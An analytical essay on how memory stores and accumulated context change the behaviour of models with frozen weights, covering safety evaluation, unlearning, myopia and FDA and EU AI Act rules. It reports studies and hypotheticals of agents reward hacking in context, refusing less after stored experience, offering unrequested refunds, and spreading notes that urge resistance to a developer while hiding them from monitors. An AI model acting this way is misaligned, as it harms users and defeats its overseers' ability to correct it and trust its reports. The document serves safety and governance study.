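In an example with invented numbers, a model does something unsafe in 0.1% of ordinary contexts, but in 20% of contexts with notes describing its earlier refusals as mistakes. The testers use no such notes, so they measure a rate of 0.1%. Six months after release, 5% of the contexts in use contain these notes. The rate is now 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20%, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times what the testers measured. The distance between the distributions of contexts in testing and in use is 0.05, so the upper bound from the inequality is 5.1%.

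The function h never changed in this example, and a million more tests without notes would still have given 0.1%. But a tester who thought to write such notes could have measured the 20% before release. This is an advantage of frozen weights, since testers can put any text that a memory store might supply into the context themselves. If the weights changed in use, h could change, and the inequality would not apply to the new model.

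Freezing also makes it easier to investigate accidents. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative worries that when a continually learning model causes harm, nobody will be able to tell whether the cause was its original training or something it learned later. With a frozen model, investigators can rerun the same context, removing one note at a time to see when the unsafe behaviour stops, but only if the product keeps a record of that context.

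### Contexts that build up in use

Evaluators can't test every context. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ contexts of just ten tokens, so they have to test a sample and hope that the rest are similar.

Evaluations can fail to predict how a deployed model will behave even when no memory store is involved. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in many unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* examines several methods for preventing this, such as mixing in harmless training data or training the model afterwards to be helpful, harmless and honest. The treated models did well on standard evaluations, but they misbehaved again when the test prompts resembled the bad training data. The models hadn't learned anything between the two tests, by any definition. The standard evaluations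 had left out prompts of that kind.

A memory store makes the choice of contexts harder because the product helps to create them. Let m_t be the contents of the store when request x_t arrives, and y_t the model's answer. Ignoring the randomness in how the software picks tokens, the product works like this:

y_t = F_θ(m_t, x_t)

m_{t+1} = G(m_t, x_t, y_t)

G is whatever procedure the software uses to write notes. θ stays constant, but each answer can affect the notes, which can affect the next answer. An evaluator who receives only the model tests it with an empty store, m₀. After 180 requests the store contains m₁₈₀, which depends on what the users asked, and their questions may depend on the model's earlier answers.

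Evaluators could run the product with simulated users for the equivalent of several months and then test it with the notes it had built up. That would be much better than testing it with no notes, but it would take longer, and real users will do things that simulated ones don't. How much this matters depends on how strongly the notes affect the model's behavior.

### Evidence that accumulated context changes conduct

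Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested this by asking a model a question, giving it something else to do, and then asking the question again. They define a shift as a change from p(y | x, ∅) to p(y | x, c), where x is the question, y the answer and c the context built up in between. The definition omits the weights because they stay the same.

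Some models spent up to ten rounds debating another model, or reading its arguments for the opposite view, on 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries. Other models read up to 80,000 words of political writing, or did their own research online, and answered 51 questions about issues such as gun control.

Geng and colleagues measured both what the models said and what they did. For the second measure, the models carried out tasks in which each available action implied a view, as choosing a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the answer or the action changed:

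| Model | Stated view after debate | Action after debate | Stated view after reading | Action after reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not tested | Not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 |
| Grok 4 | Not tested | Not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 |

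One-sided persuasion had an even larger effect on GPT-5, which changed its stated view in 72.7% of cases when the other model relied on information and in at least 60% with each of four other techniques, such as appeals to empathy or to the opinions of elites.

These rates probably overstate how much an ordinary product would change. The safety queries were ones that one model accepted and another refused, so many were borderline. A model's word choice is also partly random, so some answers would have changed without any debate. Changing an answer in response to a good argument isn't necessarily a fault, either. A developer might want a model to do that about gun control, though presumably not about whether to help with a dangerous request.

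After doing its own research, GPT-5 changed its stated view in only 1.7% of cases but its action in 9.9%, so anyone monitoring a deployed model for drift by asking for its opinions would have missed most of it. In the persuasion experiments with GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, stated views changed mostly in the early rounds, while actions kept changing as the conversation went on, so a short test could miss changes in what the model does.

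*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tests memory more directly. In one experiment, the researchers gave several models a memory of past successes and failures, using the storage and retrieval method of an agent system called AgentNet. None of the models did anything unsafe in the tests without the memory, but they sometimes did with it. The paper describes agents that became less safe as they gathered experience, and agents that started to pursue good feedback in ways their users wouldn't want. But in some of the tests, the researchers had written the remembered experiences by hand. Those tests show that memories can make an agent unsafe, but not how often a real product would save such memories.

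Putting text in a model's context doesn't always have the same effect as training the model on it. After fine-tuning on a few harmless facts about an unnamed historical figure, a model may start to answer unrelated questions as that person would. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation* reports that examples in a prompt can sometimes produce this kind of broad change too. But three of the datasets from the original fine-tuning research, which covered German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names, did not produce the effect when used in a prompt. So some of the dangers of changing weights may be smaller when the same material is only in the context.

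By the parameter definition, none of the models in these experiments learned anything after their weights were frozen. If the models had passed a safety test beforehand, the argument from fixed weights would imply that the result still held, but for some of them it wouldn't have.

### Measuring drift

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests several ways to deal with models that learn in use. One is to require a deployed model to stay within some measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and to retest it if it moves further away. This would also be a good rule for products with memory stores, but only if regulators measure distance the right way. A frozen model's weights are always zero distance from its weights at release, so a better measure might be the share of test questions that the product answers differently with its current notes loaded.

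The post also suggests finding the parts of a model that make it refuse harmful requests and checking regularly that they are intact. In a frozen model, the weights in those parts will always be intact, but a note might keep them from having their usual effect. Inspectors would therefore have to look at the model's activations while it processes real notes.

The post also warns that a continually learning model could learn from the evaluations themselves. Testers can easily avoid this with a memory store by working on a copy and deleting it afterwards. They could do the same with the weights, so the warning mainly applies to tests on the live system.

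### Locked algorithms and planned changes in US medical devices

For years, regulators of medical software have had to decide what counts as a change. Suppose a product examines photographs of skin and tells a doctor which marks need a closer look. Its model is frozen, but whenever a doctor disagrees with it, the software saves a note, and it loads notes about similar marks with later photographs. If the doctors at one clinic often dismiss a certain kind of mark as harmless, the product might flag a photograph of such a mark in January but not flag the same photograph in June.

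The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise many such products before companies can sell them. The FDA's *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software*, a 2019 discussion paper, defines an algorithm as "locked" if it always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process, so it may later give a different output for the same input.

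This definition refers to inputs and outputs, not parameters, so whether the skin product is locked depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the photograph alone, the product isn't locked, because it gave different results in January and June. If the input also includes the notes, the model may well be locked, unless the software picks tokens at random. The first reading seems closer to the purpose of the definition. A doctor who submits a photograph wants to know whether the product will treat it as it would have when the FDA reviewed the product, and doesn't think of the notes as part of the input.

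The FDA paper also lists reasons for letting an algorithm adapt, including differences between local groups of patients and the preferences of a particular doctor. The notes allow both kinds of adaptation. The paper divides adaptation into learning, in which the algorithm works out how to change, and updating, in which a new version goes into use. A manufacturer can check the new version between these two steps. A note, however, takes effect with the next photograph that matches it, without anyone releasing a new version, so there may be no natural point for a check.

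The discussion paper was a request for comments and did not set any rules. The FDA has since built on the paper's proposal to let manufacturers get planned changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) and its current version, from August 2025, recommend that such a plan describe the changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises a plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission each time. The guidance isn't binding, but it rests on a law that Congress passed in 2022.

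The FDA guidance covers changes to "the AI model" made by people and those made automatically by software, and calls the automatic ones "continuous learning". If "the AI model" means the weights, saving notes arguably doesn't change it. But the general rule on when a manufacturer needs a new authorisation covers changes to the device that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and a device that has stopped flagging a kind of mark might have become much less safe.

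It isn't clear whether saving a note modifies the device or is a normal part of using it. Hospital software stores new patient records every day, and nobody would ask for a new authorisation each time. A manufacturer could avoid the question by stating in its plan which notes the software may save. The plan could also require the product to pass a test on a fixed set of photographs with each new batch of notes before doctors use it. A manufacturer that departed from an authorised plan could face legal action, including seizure of the device.

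The FDA may also be able to catch the problem without deciding what learning is. In a later discussion paper, the agency asked how to identify and deal with performance drift in AI devices, including by detecting changes in their inputs as well as their outputs, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*. Such monitoring could detect what happened at the clinic, because the notes change the model's inputs and the missing flags change its outputs.

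### Systems that "continue to learn" in EU law

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks current AI rules, including the EU's, assume a clear line between developing a product and using it. That is only partly true of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which includes rules for systems that keep learning after release. The Act does not define learning, and different parts of it seem to rely on different ideas of it.

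Under the Act's definition, an AI system may show "adaptiveness" after deployment. Recital 12, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act, says this means "self-learning capabilities, allowing the system to change while in use". The recital refers to the system, which could easily include a memory store, and doesn't mention parameters. On a natural reading, the skin product has this capability.

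The AI Act defines training data as data for training a system by "fitting its learnable parameters", according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. Input data is data that a system receives or acquires and uses to produce an output. The doctors' corrections are therefore input data when the software saves them as notes, but would be training data if the manufacturer used them to fine-tune the model.

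Article 15 of the AI Act has a requirement for high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after their release. Developers must reduce the risk that these systems' biased outputs will influence the input for future operations, which the Act calls a feedback loop (text from AI Act Explorer). High-risk systems are mainly those in sensitive uses or in products where a fault could endanger people.

A memory store fits this description better than training does. If the skin product fails to flag a mark, the doctor may not look at it, so nobody corrects the mistake. The software might then save a note that the patient had no suspicious marks and use it as an input at the patient's next visit. An output would then have influenced a later input without any change in parameters. If "continue to learn" required such a change, Article 15 would exclude a case that matches its own description of the danger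 almost word for word. This is a good reason to read the phrase more broadly, although a court might disagree.

A related recital in the Act, on monitoring products after their release, mentions risks from systems that continue to "learn". The quotation marks are in the Act's own text, as AI Act Explorer shows, and may suggest that the drafters did not want to commit to a strict meaning.

A provider may also have to reassess a system after a "substantial modification". As Osborne Clarke reproduces the definition, a change to a system after its release is substantial if two conditions hold:

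- The provider did not foresee or plan the change in its original assessment of whether the system meets the law's requirements.
- The change affects whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems, or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

Neither condition mentions weights. Fine-tuning that leaves the system compliant and its purpose the same isn't a substantial modification, and a new set of notes could be one. But the definition is hard to apply when the notes accumulate a little every day. The manufacturer planned for the product to save notes, so in one sense it foresaw the change, even if it didn't expect the notes to teach the model to ignore a kind of mark. Perhaps 300 notes together also made the product fall short of the requirements, though no single note did.

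The EU amended the Act in July 2026 but did not change these definitions. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changes the definition of a safety component in Article 3 and adds definitions of two types of company. It also adds Article 4a, which lets more companies use sensitive personal data to look for bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Article 15 describes the same kind of feedback loop, but Article 4a doesn't require the system to be learning. Article 4a permits companies to look for such bias but does not oblige them to.

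Another amendment lets the European Commission limit how Articles 9 to 15 apply to certain products if other EU laws already protect people at least as well. Some products with memory stores could therefore fall under different rules on feedback loops.

The amendments also delay the requirements for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses such as those listed in the Act's Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. Systems on the market by then get a grace period for as long as their design stays the same. According to recital 39 of the amendments, any significant change to the design after the relevant date should require the provider to meet all the requirements.

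Suppose the skin product counts as high-risk and goes on sale in early 2028. Its design includes a frozen model and a procedure for saving notes, and notes can accumulate without either one changing. By 2030 the product could be giving quite different answers than it did at first, and its manufacturer could still argue that the design was the same.

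## Arguments that a model lacks knowledge or carries nothing between episodes

In safety arguments, people also infer from a model's fixed weights that it can't use dangerous knowledge its developers kept out of training, that it has no reason to act for the sake of later conversations, and that its goals can't change while people use it. These inferences are fairly good if only the weights count as the model, but weaker for a product with a context and a memory store.

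### Knowledge that developers kept out of the weights

Developers can try to stop a model from helping with weapons by filtering dangerous material out of its training data. They can also train a model on everything and then try to remove the knowledge, which researchers call unlearning. The safety argument is then:

1. The weights contain no knowledge of the dangerous subject.
2. The weights don't change in use, so the model never learns the subject.
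3. The model therefore can't help anyone with it.

If the filtering worked, the first two steps are true when learning is defined as a change in parameters. The conclusion requires a definition based on performance, because it holds only if nothing a user puts in the context makes the model better at the dangerous task.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, object that a prompt can supply the missing knowledge. Their main example is about animals. A model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big, striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. Its developer removes everything about tigers. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, so a user can write in the prompt that a tiger is a big, striped cat and then ask about tigers. If M is the original model, M̂ is the model after unlearning and X̂ is the removed material,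 the claim is that some prompt gives

M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂)

A better unlearning method wouldn't solve this. Ideal unlearning would produce a model indistinguishable from one that had never trained on the material, but that model could still use a definition given in its prompt. The developer could also remove the model's knowledge of stripes, but then it would be worse at answering questions about zebras. Shumailov and colleagues see the same conflict in chemistry, where a model that can answer school questions already knows much of what a bomb-maker needs. They conclude that developers must also filter a model's inputs and outputs, though they expect such filters to have limits too.

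This argument rests on examples, not an experiment. The tiger is an easy case because one short definition in familiar terms restores the concept. If Byrnes is right about linear algebra, a prompt may be unable to restore a whole science in which each concept depends on earlier ones. Removing such a science might then protect people better than removing a single term.

### What filtered models did with the missing material

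In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering the training data. They filtered out fairly harmless biology that serves as a stand-in for knowledge relevant to biological weapons. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of documents in the main stage of training.

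They tested the models on questions with four possible answers, so guessing would give 25%. Always choosing the longest answer got 46% on the original questions, so they left out those that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model never saw the options together and rated each one separately. The model page, EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, gives these scores:

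| Test | Unfiltered model | Strongly filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in biology, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Stand-in biology, options rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Filtering removed most of what little these small models knew about the subject and did almost no harm elsewhere. The effect was also hard to undo. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of scientific papers about the removed subject, over roughly 10,000 steps. The models improved but still did worse than the unfiltered model. Earlier safeguards, added after training, had typically failed within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning.

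The researchers then gave the models the missing material in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered model scored close to chance. With the right abstract in its context, it did nearly as well as the unfiltered model, according to EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance*.

By the parameter definition, the model learned from the 305 million tokens and not from the abstracts, even though the abstracts seem to have helped it more. The comparison isn't quite fair, because each abstract contained the answer to its question. O'Brien and colleagues had asked for questions that a non-expert would find trivial after reading the abstract. The result shows that a filtered model can use text about a subject it was never trained on. It is much weaker evidence that such a model could guide someone through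 a long project that requires answers no single document contains.

One defence, circuit breaking, did work against the abstracts. It trains a model to scramble its activations when a forbidden subject comes up, and models trained this way did badly even when the prompt contained the answer. But no defence worked when the researchers combined fine-tuning with abstracts in the prompt.

### Removal as a way to raise costs

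A defender of filtering can concede that the model can still help, but argue that getting its help takes more work. The user now has to find the dangerous material, realise that it is relevant and put it in the context. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, a person who can find it with a search tool could also read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is convincing if the user only wants to look up a fact, but less so if they have the papers and can't follow them, since language models are good at explaining papers.

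Training the knowledge back in is also costly. The stand-in dataset and its tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect dangerous data to be harder to get. Filtering may also work better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), removing individual tokens made the largest models as weak on the removed subject as ordinary models trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For removing whole documents, the figure was about 1/30. These figures measure what is in the weights, so they don't measure how well the larger models would use the material if someone supplied it.

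How well filtering protects against misuse therefore depends partly on the product. An agent that searches the web may find the material even if the user doesn't know what to look for. In a product with a shared memory store, one user could supply a document that the software later loads for others. But a developer that controls the context can also use this weakness to its advantage, by keeping sensitive documents outside the weights and loading them only for users it trusts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this for models that people can use only through the developer's own service. The developer can't restrict access this way for people who download the weights, because they control the context themselves.

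The difference between the definitions matters a great deal for the claim that a model can't help, but less for the claim about difficulty, which requires only that the material be hard to obtain or use.

### Whether anything done now can pay off later

A model is myopic if it cares only about how the current episode turns out, where an episode might be one conversation. Myopia is attractive for safety because a myopic model has no reason to accept a worse result today in order to gain influence next month. Some people hope to get it from fixed weights:

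1. The weights are fixed in use.
2. Nothing the model does in one conversation can therefore affect how it acts in the next.
3. Nothing it does now can therefore pay off for it later.
4. It will therefore act as if only the current conversation matters.

Step 2 follows only if nothing but the weights could connect two conversations, which would be true if the parameter definition covered every way of carrying something forward. Step 3 holds only if nothing at all connects the conversations, but a memory store does connect them.

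Deleting the memory store would not necessarily remove the connection between episodes. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a 2025 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, points out that a shared codebase or a company's chat channels can serve as long-term memory. A coding agent that leaves a comment in a file today may read it tomorrow. The agent may also change what its users later ask for.

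A separate problem with step 4 is that the presence or absence of a channel between episodes doesn't establish whether a model is myopic. People write wills although they won't be alive to benefit from them. A model could likewise care about events after the conversation even if it kept no memory and would never find out what happened. Another model might have a memory store and never use it to plan.

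### Reward hacking without weight updates

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the score's purpose. It is best known as a problem in training, where weight updates reinforce whatever scored well. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a form that requires no parameter updates, called in-context reward hacking, and credits the idea to several papers from 2024.

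One of these papers, by Alexander Pan and others, is about feedback loops between a model and the world. In their example, an agent told to increase engagement on Twitter reads its earlier tweets back into its context and makes the next ones more controversial. Engagement and toxicity both rise. The weights stay the same throughout, and the effect persists through the earlier tweets in the context.

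Chen and colleagues tested a related problem in programming. After a model wrote a program, the software reported one test that the program failed, but the researchers had made some of the tests wrong. In one case, a model changed a correct program to pass a wrong test, and the new version failed most of the 16 hidden tests. Both open and proprietary models made this kind of mistake, and training on examples with wrong tests reduced it without eliminating it. Feedback in the context can therefore replace a right answer with a wrong one. I would not read this as a sign that models want high scores, because trusting a test is usually sensible.

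The feedback can also come from another model. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one model wrote a text, another scored it, and the first revised it to raise the score. The scores could keep rising while the quality, as judged by people's preferences, stayed the same or fell. The effect was smaller with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) reports that in-context reinforcement learning can make honest models reward hack.

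A memory store can extend such loops over many conversations. *Your Agent May Misevolve* describes a customer service agent whose memory links refunds with good feedback, so it starts offering refunds nobody asked for. The researchers wrote 40 such cases in sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of them, leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had worked before over what the user or the business needed. In one medical case, the agent's past successes led it to recommend deep breathing to a user with a gunshot wound.

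A model's behavior could get worse over many conversations even if the model is perfectly myopic, with no goals beyond the current conversation. The refund agent may aim only to satisfy the current customer, using notes about what satisfied earlier ones. Myopia can therefore be an argument against planning across conversations, but ruling out harmful drift requires examining how notes from earlier conversations affect later ones.

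### Incentives to change one's own future inputs

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when learners start to exploit such loops. Their main example is a news recommender rewarded for predicting what users will click. It can earn more reward by improving its predictions or by making its users easier to predict, for instance by driving away the unpredictable ones.

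They distinguish whether an incentive is present, revealed and pursued. An incentive to drive users away is *present* if doing so would improve the score. It is *revealed* to a learner if the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually acts on it. A learner can fail to pursue a revealed incentive, perhaps because it isn't capable enough.

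One of their tests is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point in the current round and loses a whole point in the next. A learner that always defects therefore averages −1/2 per round, while one that always cooperates averages 0. The researchers trained learners to maximise only the current reward, so a myopic learner should defect.

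Ordinary learners nearly always took the immediate reward instead of cooperating. But the result often changed under population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Learners that had cooperated in earlier rounds were now receiving the benefits, so they scored higher and were copied. The reward was unchanged and each learner's own training was still myopic, but the copying favoured learners that gave up something now for a better position later.

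A different learning method, Q-learning, failed even without an outer process, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. This is probably because a learner that cooperates now usually cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperating tends to coincide with high rewards. Training a learner only for the current reward therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be myopic.

Krueger and colleagues also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner that invested in one copy left the benefits to another learner. This remedy mostly worked in their simple tests but not in a simulated news service.

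### Having a channel and having training to use it

All of Krueger's learners were still changing their parameters, so these experiments are about what training can produce. To apply them to a frozen model, we need to ask whether its training ever rewarded it for effects beyond the current episode. A memory store may create an incentive for such effects when a product is released, but if the weights are already fixed, no further training can reveal it.

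Training can, however, teach a model to write text because of its effect on a later attempt. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model attempts a task, writes a reflection on the result and tries again. The reflection receives the reward from the second attempt. If that reward is high enough, the software stores the reflection for use in later episodes, and the weights change to favour reflections that worked. The model could still count as myopic if both attempts belong to one episode, but not if each attempt is a separate episode.

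Companies can also select for effects that outlast a single conversation, though less obviously, when they choose which model to release. Suppose a developer trains several versions on single conversations and keeps the one whose users return most often over a month. This is somewhat like population-based training, because it favours versions whose answers today bring people back later. A few such choices would exert much weaker pressure than the thousands of updates in an experiment, but the developer could easily overlook them when describing the training as myopic.

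A channel and training to use it can occur separately:

| | No training to use a channel | Training to use a channel |
|---|---|---|
| **No channel in the product** | Conversations are close to independent | The model may look for another route, such as files it can edit |
| **A channel in the product** | Notes can carry habits forward without any planning | The model may write notes for the sake of later conversations |

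The argument mostly succeeds only in the top-left case, and fixed weights alone don't show that a product belongs there. To show that, the developer would have to trace where the model's outputs go and check what its training rewarded. The difference between the definitions therefore matters for any product with notes, and even without notes the conclusion needs evidence about training.

### Whether deployment can change a system's goals

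In training, a model that scores well gets weight updates that make similar behaviour more likely. If it has goals, this process presumably produced them. Some people conclude that deployment can't change a frozen model's goals, because its weights no longer change.

This is true if a goal is a fixed rule for what to pursue in each context, since the rule can't change unless the weights do. But the same rule can produce different aims in different contexts. A model that is always disposed to follow instructions will try to shorten an essay for one user and lengthen one for another. The safety conclusion holds only if the aims themselves remain acceptable, so it requires a behaviour definition of change.

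Instructions are a harmless case because developers expect them to change what a model does. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, worries about changes that nobody requests. He uses "memory" for learning during deployment that lasts beyond one session, whether or not it changes weights. Most of what an agent remembers, such as where to file reports, will just help it do its job, but some new beliefs change how it acts on its existing values. Herd compares this to a child who becomes a vegetarian after finding out that meat comes from killing animals. An AI that aims to be helpful and harmless to people might conclude that some animals or AIs count as people, store that conclusion, and act quite differently.

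One could object that neither the child nor the AI has changed goals. The child may have cared about animals all along and only found out what that implied. I think this is often the better description, but it doesn't help the safety argument much. A developer that approved of an AI's concern for people presumably didn't have other AIs in mind, and would want to know about the change whatever it was called.

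Developers also have a strong reason to add memory, because it makes agents more useful. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), memory raised one frozen agent's success rate to 2.6 times that of a version with a fixed set of documents. Herd doubts that developers can neatly separate the learning that makes agents useful from the learning that shifts their values.

*Your Agent May Misevolve* provides some of the best evidence that stored experience can change a model's behavior without anyone intending it. The researchers had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary software problems for three rounds and write down the strategies it found. They then tested it on requests for harmful code, with those strategies in its context. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, though its weights were the same. The attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, so many of the requests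 it no longer refused still didn't produce working harmful code.

It's hard to tell whether this agent's goals had changed. Perhaps pages of programming advice made it treat every request as a programming problem and miss the harm. That would be closer to distraction than to a new goal. The result also comes from only one agent with one model.

### Selection among notes

The argument about goals assumes that only training selects for them. A memory store allows another kind of selection, because some notes get copied and reused more than others. Redwood Research's post discusses how this could make a rare disposition common. In its example, an AI dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It usually does nothing important about this but occasionally writes a note urging later instances to do more. Instances that accept the note have a reason to write similar ones.

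Whether the disposition spreads depends on how many new notes each note leads to. Suppose the AI spontaneously writes such a note in one conversation out of 10,000, which a tester could easily miss. The software loads each note into five later conversations, and in 40% of these the AI writes another. Each note then leads to two more on average, and the tenth round of copying produces about a thousand new notes. If the AI writes another note in only 10% of these conversations, each note leads to half a note on average, and the original leads to about one more in total before the copying stops.

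Goals that involve influencing the future may have an advantage in this process, since they give an AI a reason to pass them on, unlike a preference for short sentences. The advantage doesn't come from weight updates, so freezing the weights can't remove it. But Redwood Research described this danger as speculative, with no clear examples at the time, and the results from the coding agent don't provide one. That agent's notes made it refuse less often, but nobody showed that the notes contained a goal or spread because of one.

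Fixed weights do help the developer respond. Without its notes, the AI is still the one the developer released, so the developer can delete the notes and start again, or use a copy without access to them to monitor the other instances. That copy may miss bad actions because it lacks the background in the notes. The developer could instead ask the AI to read the notes and report anything suspicious, but if the notes persuade the AI, it may decide not to report them.
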